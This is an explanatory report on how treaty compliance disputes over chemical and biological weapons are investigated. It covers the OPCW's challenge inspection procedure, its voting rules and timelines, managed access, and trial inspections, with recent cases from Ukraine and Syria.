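# Challenge inspections and multilateral fact-finding in disputes over treaty compliance

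## What a compliance dispute is and who investigates it

A compliance dispute begins when one state party to a treaty (a state bound by the treaty) accuses another of breaking it, and the other denies the charge. In arms control, the dispute is usually about something outsiders cannot observe, such as a hidden stockpile or an attack on a battlefield that diplomats cannot reach. States have therefore written fact-finding procedures into some of their treaties, and have improvised other procedures when the written ones did not suit them. These procedures range in strength from little more than the right to call a meeting to the challenge inspection, which allows international inspectors to go at short notice to any place in the accused country but which no state has ever requested.

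The war in Ukraine provides a typical example of a compliance dispute. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of using banned chemicals against Ukrainian troops. They named tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and said that Russia's military leadership supported the practice. The Kremlin called the accusations "baseless", according to reports in a press digest from the Indian defence institute IDSA (2025). Within days Ukraine asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, to investigate. Russia also complained to the OPCW, submitting a request on 7 July about alleged chemical weapons use in Ukraine, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

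A compliance dispute between states probably will not go before a judge, although a similar dispute within a country would. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) notes that the international system has no supreme body with authority to punish a breach. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The chemical weapons treaty lets states take a dispute there "by mutual consent", but no state has done so, and Dunworth thinks this condition probably makes the clause redundant. A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance for all questions of international law, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not done so when the Marshall Islands tried to sue the nuclear-armed states over disarmament.

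An accusing state can still go to the UN Security Council, where Russia holds a veto. It can also leave the treaty or take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses as a response to another state's breach. It is unclear whether the law allows countermeasures under an arms control treaty, and Dunworth adds that they are politically difficult without credible, independent confirmation of a breach.

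A fact-finding procedure is meant to provide that confirmation. A government that already trusts Dutch intelligence doesn't need an inspector's findings, and a government allied to Russia may not accept them. The procedure matters most to the many other states that can't check for themselves and don't want to take either side's word. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) write that the judgement of an allegation depends on how grave it is, how credible its source is, what investigative tools and resources the treaty offers, and the political context. A well-designed procedure can improve the tools but can do little about the political context.

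### Three treaties

The oldest relevant agreement is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in force since 1928. It prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war but does not prohibit possessing them, and it has no provisions for verifying compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A state party that suspects another of violating the convention can consult that state or lodge a complaint with the Security Council.

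The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) dates from 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons outright, including their use, and requires states that own them to destroy them. Members must also declare their relevant stockpiles and chemical plants and open them to inspectors from the OPCW, which the treaty created. Article IX sets out what a state may do when it suspects another of violating the treaty, including requesting a challenge inspection as the strongest step. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) exists alongside all three treaties and allows the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons.

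### Routine inspections and accusations

Most of what OPCW inspectors do is routine and implies no suspicion of the state they visit. A state declares its sites, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. For 2025 the organisation planned 200 inspections of the chemical industry, and by early October it had carried out 154, in 37 countries. Its inspectors also watch states destroy old weapons. By the end of August 2025 Japan had reported destroying 133,659 of the 163,714 declared chemical weapons that it abandoned in China, and the OPCW had verified the figure. Dunworth describes routine inspections as confidence-building measures, whereas a challenge inspection arises from one state's direct allegation against another.

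A routine inspection starts from a list that the inspected state wrote, so a state that leaves a site off the list can pass every inspection of the sites on it. Syria, for example, joined the CWC in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). The inspectors were not fooled for long, and the OPCW's Director-General reported years of "obstruction and deception" to the member states. The organisation's experts could begin working through the undeclared locations with a cooperative government only after Assad fell in December 2024, and they visited four of them in August 2025.

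An inquiry into an alleged treaty violation has to start from a hostile party's claim about a place or event, rather than from the accused's own records. The accused has every reason to describe it differently. The inquiry often starts late, after gas has dispersed or witnesses have scattered.

### Facts, attribution and breach

The word "investigation" covers three separate tasks, and a good deal of confusion in these disputes comes from running them together.

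A compliance dispute involves three tasks. The first is to find out what happened, such as whether there was a toxic chemical in a trench and, if so, which one. The second is attribution, or determining who was responsible. The third is to decide whether the conduct broke the treaty, which is a question of law and, in practice, also of politics.

The Ukrainian case shows why what happened, who was responsible and whether it breached the treaty are separate questions. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW has sent experts there on three technical assistance visits, in which its teams help a state to collect and analyse samples. After each visit, they reported that CS, a common tear gas, was present on the battlefield. This finding of fact does not establish who put the gas there, and each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons. Nor does it settle the legal question by itself, because the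 CWC allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Whether its use is a breach depends on the purpose and setting, which a laboratory cannot determine from a sample.

The Dutch and German agencies, by contrast, took all three steps in a single statement. They said which chemicals Russian troops had used, held the Russian leadership responsible, and said the chemicals were banned. Governments are free to do this, but international bodies usually divide the work. In Syria, one OPCW team, the Fact-Finding Mission, examines whether a chemical attack took place, and a second, the Investigation and Identification Team, tries to identify the perpetrators. In October 2025 the Fact-Finding Mission still had 16 reported incidents pending. Both teams report to the member states, which decide what should happen to the state concerned.

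The division lets an accused government accept that something happened, deny that it was responsible, and hope that the third step never comes. But requiring inspectors to rule on guilt whenever they took a soil sample seems worse, because far fewer states would then allow sampling.

### The parts of a fact-finding procedure

The procedures differ a great deal in their names and legal bases, but one can take any of them apart with the same six questions:

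- Who may start it?
- Who may stop it?
- Must the accused state consent?
- What access do the investigators get?
- Who analyses the evidence?
- Who receives the report?

Under the CWC, only states can start an inquiry. The Director-General reminded them in October 2025 that the OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation", however credible the allegation. If no government is willing to accept the diplomatic consequences of asking, there is no investigation. Even a request may not be enough to start one. The OPCW replied to Russia's request of 7 July on the same day, met Russian diplomats on 18 July and sent them written questions on 21 July. Russia answered on 17 September, in Russian only, and the OPCW wrote back on 3 October. Nearly three months after the request, the two were still exchanging notes about what a response might look like.

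States can stop a procedure formally. For example, members of the OPCW's governing council can vote to block a challenge inspection before it begins. States can also stop a procedure without a vote, by not answering letters, refusing visas or leaving it unfunded.

How much the accused state's consent matters depends on where the evidence is. When a state is accused of using a weapon, the evidence is often on the victim's territory, and the victim can invite investigators in without asking the accused. This is why the OPCW could collect evidence in Ukraine. An accusation of making or storing a weapon is much harder to investigate because the evidence is on the accused's own territory. A procedure that requires the accused's consent may therefore work tolerably well for accusations of use but hardly at all for accusations of production or storage.

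Investigators want access that lets them enter a site, take samples, read documents, and talk to people without a minder in the room. On their August 2025 visit to Syria, the OPCW's experts interviewed officials from the old regime's treaty office, took a sample at one undeclared location, and collected documents to analyse. Samples from an earlier visit, in April, had shown traces of nerve agents. Assad's government had obstructed the OPCW for more than a decade and had tried and failed to mislead it. By 2025 the government in Damascus had changed, while the treaty was the same and the inspectors' rights were more or less the same.

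The samples then need a laboratory that both sides will find hard to dismiss. The OPCW sends its samples to designated laboratories, which have passed its tests. It also needs an unbroken chain of custody, a record showing that each sample was under control at all times. Without that record, an accused state can claim that someone tampered with a sample, and nobody can disprove it.

The report may go to the requesting state alone, to a committee of governments, or to the public. Ukraine asked the OPCW to share the reports of all three visits with every member state and to publish them. Without that request, the public might know much less. A state that controls the release of a report can hold back an embarrassing one, so the number of published reports may understate how many were written.

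It helps to settle the procedure for an investigation before anyone makes an accusation. Revill and colleagues find that treaty regimes often have room to improvise, but that improvised methods are more open to criticism when political tension is high. That is when states need them. An accused state that cannot fault the evidence will criticize the procedure instead, and a procedure devised recently for that one case is easy to criticize.

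### How the OPCW works

The OPCW appears in most of the disputes that follow, so its anatomy is worth knowing. It has three organs.

The Conference of the States Parties consists of all 193 OPCW member states. It meets every year in The Hague to oversee the treaty, review compliance, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and elect the second organ, the Executive Council. The Council's 41 member states serve two-year terms and direct the organisation between Conferences. The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, consists of the staff and inspectors under the Director-General. They gather the evidence and write the reports but have no vote.

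The Secretariat therefore knows the most about a case but has the least power over its outcome, even when there is no dispute. In 2025 the Secretariat and the new Syrian authorities agreed that some abandoned weapons would be too dangerous to move and that the only workable option was to destroy them quickly on site, but they still had to ask the Council to authorise it. Member states also decide the consequences for a state that breaks the rules. In 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. After the change of government, it asked the Council to evaluate whether to restore Syria's full rights. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that the organisation restored the vote in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances".

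By tradition, these bodies decide by consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority. Votes have become more common. In remarks carried by China Daily (2025), Wang Daxue, who led China's delegation to the 2025 Conference, complained that states now vote by default and blamed "politicization and division". A divided vote does give the losing side a reason to call the result political, but in a compliance dispute, consensus gives a veto to the accused state and every state that supports it.

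### The budget crisis of 2026

Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, became the OPCW's fifth Director-General in July 2026. On 23 November she told member states that the organisation was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Unpaid American dues caused most of the shortfall, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United States is the largest contributor, and by October it had paid only about 20% of what it owed for the year, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Koblentz adds that the United States had also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

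Dallafior announced a pause in operational activities in December to assess the situation, and the destruction of munitions in Syria may have to stop. She also warned that operations could cease from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). When the Conference approved the budget a year earlier, it had already recognised the "negative consequences" of late payment for the organisation's operations (OPCW, 2025). That same autumn, Dallafior's predecessor had told the Council that it could not expect the staff to keep meeting growing demands without paying for them.

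The arrears do not affect the right of any party to the CWC to demand a challenge inspection. But such an inspection needs a trained team that can leave at very short notice, with equipment, transport and laboratories ready. A government considering a request at the end of 2026 would have good reason to wonder whether the OPCW could send such a team.

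## How a challenge inspection is requested, filtered and timed

Before requesting a challenge inspection, a state can check with the Director-General that the staff can act on a request at once, under Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex, the treaty's technical appendix on inspections. If they cannot, the Director-General must keep the state informed of when they will be able to. Part X, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, has 61 paragraphs, many of which set a limit in hours. Negotiators in Geneva took eight years to get from the first American draft to the final version, and their disagreements help explain several of the odder rules.

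### The American draft and its opponents

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one state could ask to inspect another, but in the Soviet view the other state could refuse. In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush took to Geneva an American draft treaty that removed the right to refuse. Any party could ask to inspect another party's government facilities on 48 hours' notice. Washington called this an "open invitation", according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide published during the talks.

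Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal "truly shocked the international community" because until then states had monitored arms control agreements only with satellites, spies and other means of their own. The claim about monitoring is a little too strong, since the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone already provided for special inspections. But the two superpowers did not begin even routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

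The American draft, remembered as inspection "anytime, anywhere", required states to admit inspectors only to government and military facilities. A separate article covered all other sites, and there a state could refuse. Bernauer traces the split to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Soviet government immediately saw that inspectors could demand entry to all of its chemical plants, because the state owned them, while most American plants were private. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet pamphlet in the Marxists Internet Archive, called this "an absolutely unacceptable condition" and said that the inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets. The pamphlet is propaganda, and it also claims that the Americans' real purpose was to wreck the talks, but its complaint about ownership was fair. In April 1986 the United States extended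 the no-refusal rule to private plants that supplied goods or services to a government.

Britain tried to break the deadlock the same year by proposing that an inspected state could, in exceptional cases, offer something short of full access. Delegations discussed alternatives such as photographs, a partial visit, or samples from around the site. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted "mandatory challenge inspections without right of refusal", in the words of a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

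Until the Soviet Union changed its mind, other governments with doubts did not need to object themselves. Bernauer observes that it became clear only after 1987 how many states had been uneasy all along. China, Argentina, Brazil, India and Yugoslavia were all reluctant, but did not explain their reasons in any detail.

The remaining dispute was mostly about control. Delegations of every political group worried that a hostile state would use inspections to embarrass a rival or spy on it. The American draft would have sent each no-refusal request to a panel of five states, which could turn it down. Two members would be Western, two socialist and one non-aligned, with permanent places for the United States and the Soviet Union. Most delegations, including most Western ones, disliked this because they thought it discriminatory and saw that the single non-aligned member would often have the casting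 vote. The Soviet Union suggested in 1987 that a state that abused the procedure should compensate its victim. Another proposal was to set quotas on requests.

Delegations also disagreed about who should decide, after an inspection, whether the accused state had broken the treaty. The United States wanted no vote on that question. France regarded a challenge inspection as a matter between two states, which should end as soon as the accuser was satisfied. India and some other non-aligned countries replied that the two states might agree for political reasons to overlook a real violation, and that this could hurt everyone else.

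GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report from the US Congress's audit office, still listed challenge inspections among the unresolved issues. By then, however, there were signs that Washington was moving towards the British idea of letting the inspected state cover up sensitive equipment, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. In October 1991 the chairman of the talks circulated a four-page paper, the UN's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for the final wording. Australia proposed a text of the whole treaty in March 1992, and the conference finished its work on 3 September, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

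The retreat from "any time, anywhere" inspections was an American concession, but hardly a unilateral one, because Moscow had given up its right of refusal five years earlier. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief that called the treaty a bad deal for America, counted the retreat as unilateral. In one respect the final text goes further than the 1984 draft, because the duty to admit inspectors covers private sites as well as government ones.

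### Making the request

Article IX of the treaty (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) gives each state party the right to request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another state party's territory or elsewhere under that state's "jurisdiction or control". This includes military bases abroad.

In Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, discusses the United States naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on Cuban soil. If Cuba requested an inspection there, the United States would have to admit the inspectors, and Cuba, as host, would have to help them. The rule is weaker if the host country has not joined the treaty, because that country cannot be made to open its territory to inspectors. The state that runs the base must then take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors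 in and, if it fails, show that it tried.

The request goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer whom the accuser wants to send. It must also identify the treaty provisions at stake, describe what the accused state may have done and in what circumstances, and include "all appropriate information" on which the concern rests. During the negotiations, states with good intelligence services feared that having to provide such information would force them to reveal their sources, but the word "appropriate" leaves them a good deal of room to decide what to disclose.

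The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it contains the required items. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the accuser supply it. At this stage, nobody on the staff judges whether the accusation is likely to be true.

The request need not give the exact location. The accuser can withhold it until the Director-General needs it to notify the accused, 12 hours before the team lands. The accuser must then identify the site as precisely as it can, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground. Negotiators had discussed naming the site late to leave less time to clean up evidence. As a side effect, the Council may have to decide whether to stop an inspection without knowing its location.

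### The vote to stop it

The Council can halt the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. This requires a three-quarters majority of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may not take part in the decision.

Because the threshold is a share "of all its members", a government that abstains or is absent in effect helps the accuser. If neither party to the dispute sits on the Council, 11 members can let the inspection go ahead by not voting against it. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain and the threshold is still 31, so nine are enough. Asada calls this a "red light" formula and concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. He adds that the rule would shape the debate, because opponents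 would have to show that the request was frivolous or abusive, whereas under the opposite rule the accuser would have to persuade a majority to support it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, has the opposite rule. An on-site inspection would need 30 votes in favour from the 51-member Executive Council, so 22 governments could prevent one by abstaining or staying away. If a quarter of the members of each council supported a request, a quarter opposed it and the rest abstained to avoid offending anyone, the chemical inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not.

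Many governments would prefer not to offend anyone, so the choice between a green-light and a red-light rule probably matters more than the exact size of the majority. Under a green-light rule, like that of the test-ban treaty, the accuser has to assemble a public coalition against the accused in a few days. The American draft of 1984 also had a green-light rule, since a five-state panel had to approve each inspection. The drawback of a red-light rule is that some bad requests will get through. The CWC uses a red-light rule and deals with abuse afterwards.

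The Council would have little time to consider a request, as a 2002 exercise shows. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed a fictional American request. The letter reaches the Director-General at 7.45 on a Monday morning, and the chairman calls the Council together for one o'clock. That leaves members less than seven hours to hear the staff, consult their capitals and vote. Opponents fail to get enough votes to stop the inspection. The United States sat on the Council that year and the fictional accused state did not, so ten members could have let the inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

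### From notice to access

There is no real request to go by, so the rest of the timetable also needs an invented case. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could draw only on the treaty and its own regulations when it described the steps in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview it updated in May 2004.

Suppose one state accuses another of making nerve agent at an undeclared pesticide plant. The accuser files its request at 08:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, and the Council does not block it. The Director-General gives the minimum notice to the accused state, which uses all the time the treaty allows.

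| Time | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March, 20:00 | The Council's time to vote runs out; the accused learns the location | 12 hours after the request; 12 hours before arrival |
| Tue 2 March, 08:00 | The team lands at the point of entry | |
| Tue 2 March, 20:00 | The accused starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| Wed 3 March, 08:00 | The accused proposes a different perimeter | 24 hours after arrival |
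| Wed 3 March, 20:00 | The team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Sat 6 March, 20:00 | Talks on the perimeter end; the team gets access | 72 hours at the site; 108 hours after arrival |
| Wed 10 March, 08:00 | The inspection ends | 84 hours |

The time from notice to access is 120 hours, or five days. A real case might start more slowly. The treaty requires the team to arrive "in the minimum time possible" but does not provide aircraft. In the 2002 exercise, the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew to the country each had ten free seats a day, and no charter or military aircraft was available.

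Much of the delay comes from settling the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors will examine. The accuser draws it first. It must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The accused may then propose another line, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site. This alternative line must contain the whole area that the accuser asked for, so the accused cannot leave out an awkward building, but it can draw the line further out and use up the time.

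A wider perimeter has some value to a state with something to hide, because traces of chemical weapons production are likely to be weaker further from the buildings. While the talks go on, the inspectors may work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter, where they can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water, and point monitoring instruments inward. Production is hard to carry out without releasing traces, so samples from the band might reveal it before the inspectors enter the site.

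The inspectors also watch the exits from the band. They can log and film the traffic and, within limits, look inside vehicles that leave, but they may not inspect people or their personal cars. Their watch may not begin until 48 hours after the accused state is warned. In the example, that state knows the location from Monday evening but need not record any traffic until Tuesday evening. For the next 24 hours it keeps the record itself, unless it chooses to let the inspectors do so. Asada thinks such a record would be "utterly meaningless" if the state meant to hide something, which seems right.

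One reason the delay may not matter, which Asada takes from the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, is that five days are not enough to clean a chemical weapons plant. Modern instruments could find traces of the agent in the vessels where workers made it, even after thorough scrubbing. This argument seems good for the pesticide plant, provided that the inspectors reach the vessels. It is much less reassuring if the accusation concerns a few hundred filled shells in a warehouse, because two unwatched days are enough to load them onto a lorry.

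An undeclared site gets more time before inspectors enter than a declared one. At a declared chemical plant, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and gets access after a briefing of no more than three hours. The undeclared plant in the example gets another 81 hours, presumably because an undeclared site might be anything, including a missile base with no connection to chemical weapons, and its owner would want time to prepare it for inspectors.

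These limits apply to inspections of suspect places. Under paragraph 19 of Article IX, investigations of alleged chemical weapons use follow separate rules in Part XI of the Verification Annex.

### Inside the site

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours and can stay longer only if the accused state agrees. The Director-General decides how many inspectors to send and picks them from a list of specially designated staff. None of them may come from the accusing or the accused state. They must begin with the least intrusive effective methods and may collect only facts relevant to the suspicion. The team and the accused state negotiate how much inspectors see in any particular room under managed access rules, which let the state shield secrets unrelated to the treaty.

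The accuser may send an observer, who can be a national of its own or of a third state party. The observer can talk to the accuser's embassy throughout. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they find and consider the observer's recommendations, but need not follow them. The accused decides how far into the site the observer may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that the observer is not subject to the treaty's confidentiality rules, which gives the accused good reason for caution. The accused may refuse the observer altogether, but the final report must then record the refusal.

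### The report and the bill

If the inspectors in the example are back in The Hague by 08:00 on Thursday 11 March, they must give the Director-General a preliminary report by 08:00 on Sunday. It goes at once to the accuser, the accused and the Council. The accused receives a draft of the final report by 30 March, 20 days after the inspection, and may ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat should agree where it can, but it makes the decision. The final report is due by 9 April, 30 days after the inspection, and goes to every state party.

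The report has to give the facts and assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. The assessment is important when the accused state has obstructed them, because a team that spends three days outside a locked building can still report that it was denied entry, even though it cannot report what was inside.

The Council then reviews the report. It must address whether any breach has occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Asada links the cautious verb "address" to the American campaign against any vote on compliance. The non-aligned states still got a review by a multilateral body, and the Council can recommend action to the Conference. Both the accuser and the accused may take part in the review, although neither could vote on whether to stop the inspection.

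After the inspection, abstentions help the accused instead of the accuser. The Council needed 31 of its 41 votes to block the inspection, but it now needs its ordinary two-thirds majority, 28 votes, to act on the results. An accuser might therefore get inspectors into the plant quite easily and come away with strong evidence, yet still find that the Council cannot agree to call it a breach.

Paragraph 23 retains a small part of the Soviet compensation proposal. If the accuser has abused the procedure, the Council must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the costs of the inspection. Article IX does not define abuse, but it treats abuse and breach as separate questions, so an accuser does not owe money just because the inspectors find nothing. The same two-thirds rule also protects the accuser, since 14 members could keep the Council from charging it.

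## How an inspected state protects its secrets, and what trial inspections showed

A state with no chemical weapons may still have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a building. The pesticide plant in the example above might use a secret process, and a military depot might hold a new missile. Under managed access, the accused state can negotiate with the inspectors over what they see in each place.

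### Managed access

The bargaining starts at the briefing before the inspection, where the accused state may point out the equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan naming the parts of the site they want to enter. The accused state can propose changes at any stage, which the inspectors must consider but need not accept. The two sides also negotiate whether the inspectors may take samples in a given place, and which tasks the accused state's staff will do for them.

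Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists measures the accused state may take. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, put shrouds over equipment and stores, log off computers and turn off instrument displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as schedules, or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a building, instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

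Inspectors looking for nerve agent lose little information when someone covers a radar screen, but they could lose more when sample analysis is limited. A yes-or-no test for scheduled chemicals would protect the pesticide plant's process, which a full analysis of its waste water might reveal to a competitor. However, the treaty bans toxic chemicals as weapons whether or not they are scheduled. CS, the tear gas in the Ukrainian samples, is not on any schedule, so a laboratory limited to this test would not report it.

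An accused state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means. The same duty applies to each shrouded object, closed building or vehicle. The state might lift part of a shroud or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, points out in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that demonstrating compliance is a right as well as an obligation. An innocent state can use this right to show the inspectors more than they asked to see.

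"Every reasonable effort" is a loose standard, and the inspectors can't force their way in. Other governments have to judge from the inspectors' report whether what the inspected state offered in place of access was good enough.

### Choosing among the buildings

Suppose the site has 20 similar buildings, one of them holds illegal shells, and the accused lets the inspectors enter five. If they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the right one. Entering ten raises the chance to 50%, and they would have to enter 19 to reach 95%. If the shells are spread over two buildings, the chance of entering at least one of the two is higher, about 45% with five visits and about 76% with ten.

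Finding nothing in five buildings therefore shouldn't change many minds. A government that initially gave the accusation a 50% chance of being true would still put it at about 43% after five clean buildings and 33% after ten. Visiting more buildings also leaves less time for each. In 84 hours, a team that stays together has nearly 17 hours per building if it visits five and about eight if it visits ten.

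The inspectors can probably do better than chance, because they choose the buildings and may have spent three days taking samples and watching traffic at the perimeter. But an accused state that expects this could make the building that holds the shells look ordinary and another look suspicious. Choosing buildings by lot protects the inspectors against this, but it doesn't help if the state can move the shells after the draw, or if the inspectors walk past the shells without recognising them.

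### Warrants and the President's power to refuse

National law can also limit what inspectors see. The treaty requires "the greatest degree of access" but lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, those rules can require a warrant. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that would escort the inspectors, sets out the procedure in *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. Whoever runs a private site has four hours to consent after receiving notice. If they do not, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

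A criminal warrant requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect that a search will find evidence of a crime. The US government would have to argue to a US judge that the accusation might well be true, perhaps while its diplomats in The Hague were calling it baseless. The accusing state might have the best evidence, and it is free to withhold intelligence. The US Code also provides for administrative warrants, which a judge must issue promptly once the government has sworn to a set list of facts, but the bureau's rules on challenge inspections require a criminal warrant. The Executive Council could therefore let a weakly supported request proceed, and a single judge could then refuse the warrant.

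Britain has a simpler arrangement. Under its *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, an official authorisation gives inspectors the same rights of access and entry as the treaty's annex does.

The US Code's *National security exception* (2019), which Congress passed in 1998, goes well beyond warrants by allowing the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States on finding that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

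The argument against this clause is that it restores the right of refusal that the United States had pressed the Soviet Union to give up. Under Part X, a state may manage inspectors' access to protect its national security, but may not turn them away. Nor may it invoke security or its constitution to conceal a breach. If enough other countries passed a clause like the American one, challenge inspections would be voluntary again.

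In the clause's defence, it permits a refusal without requiring one, and the President must act consistently with "the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". It also does not change what the United States owes other countries, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. A President who turned away a challenge inspection would still be breaking the CWC, and every other party would know it. This seems legally right, but it would be little comfort to an accuser whose inspectors were kept out, and the clause makes a refusal easier to defend at home.

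### Practice inspections at military sites

While diplomats in Geneva argued over whether a state could prove its compliance without giving away its secrets, a few governments tested this with practice inspections at their own bases. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that Britain believed it was the first to do so (Hansard, 1989). Another minister reported in November 1990 that Britain had completed six practice challenge inspections over two years, all at government-owned facilities (Hansard, 1990). The programme tested whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security, particularly at sensitive sites.

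John Walker of the British Foreign Office later presented the lessons of these trials at the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited. The most important was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the hosts prepare the site carefully. Walker advised hosts who did not know an answer to go and find it, because a wrong or incomplete answer would do harm. In some trials, the hosts were so helpful that the inspectors suspected they were being led around. Walker recommended that inspectors follow the paperwork, check whatever the hosts told them, and avoid building the mission around their equipment.

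West Germany held its trial in August 1989 at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares, with some 35 ammunition stores. Five inspectors had to establish whether anyone was making or storing chemical weapons there. The depot had a few days' warning. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the team began by questioning the commander, and the official escort blocked answers about manpower and guards because it considered them irrelevant.

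The inspectors then toured the depot by bus, looking at staff clothing, waste treatment and any stunted plants. They walked through the administrative area, including the medical station, workshops and scrapyard, before they saw any ammunition. A depot that handles nerve agent needs decontamination equipment and rescue facilities, and its staff will be careful about their safety. The inspectors found that these indirect signs gave them an "unexpectedly clear" picture. In the ammunition area they examined a repair unit, a goods depot and two of the stores. They stopped after about six hours because they did not expect to learn more.

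The German government concluded that an inspection like this could dispel suspicion with "sufficient certainty" without exposing secrets. That is rather generous, because nobody had hidden any chemical shells for the inspectors to find. The trial showed that a compliant depot could appear compliant, but it did not show that inspectors would detect a violation. If one of the 35 stores had held chemical shells, a random visit to two stores would have had about a 6% chance of finding it. Detection would therefore have depended almost entirely on indirect signs, which a careful violator would try to remove.

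Some of the ammunition was also in sealed containers, which the team could not open without breaking the seals. The experts explained how to use X-rays, or even a stethoscope, to tell a shell full of liquid from one full of explosive. But the report recommended a practical trial of mobile equipment and sample analysis to learn how much time and effort they would take.

Its other recommendations were more modest, and several resemble provisions in the final treaty. They included covering papers, switching off computers, limiting the length of the briefing and defining the rights of the accuser's observer. The Germans also wanted inspection teams to bring support staff to close the exits and check vehicles, which five people could not have done on a site of that size.

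By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some with OPCW staff. Tucker thought these trials were of limited value because the teams had only about ten people. The fictional target at the workshop was an industrial complex of about 700 acres, nearly twice the size of the German depot, with several plants making farm chemicals and light machinery. A site like that needed three times as many inspectors. Tucker expected inspectors in a real case to find a pattern of oddities more often than filled shells.

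### The OPCW's own rehearsals

No one has requested a challenge inspection, but the OPCW still trains for one. In May 2025, 13 of its inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance, sampling and chain of custody with real chemical agents, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The scenarios included challenge inspections. In December 2024, ten people had set up and run a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. Another 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation, because under managed access they have to negotiate entry almost everywhere they go. The OPCW listed these exercises without giving results, so it is hard to tell how well the inspectors did.

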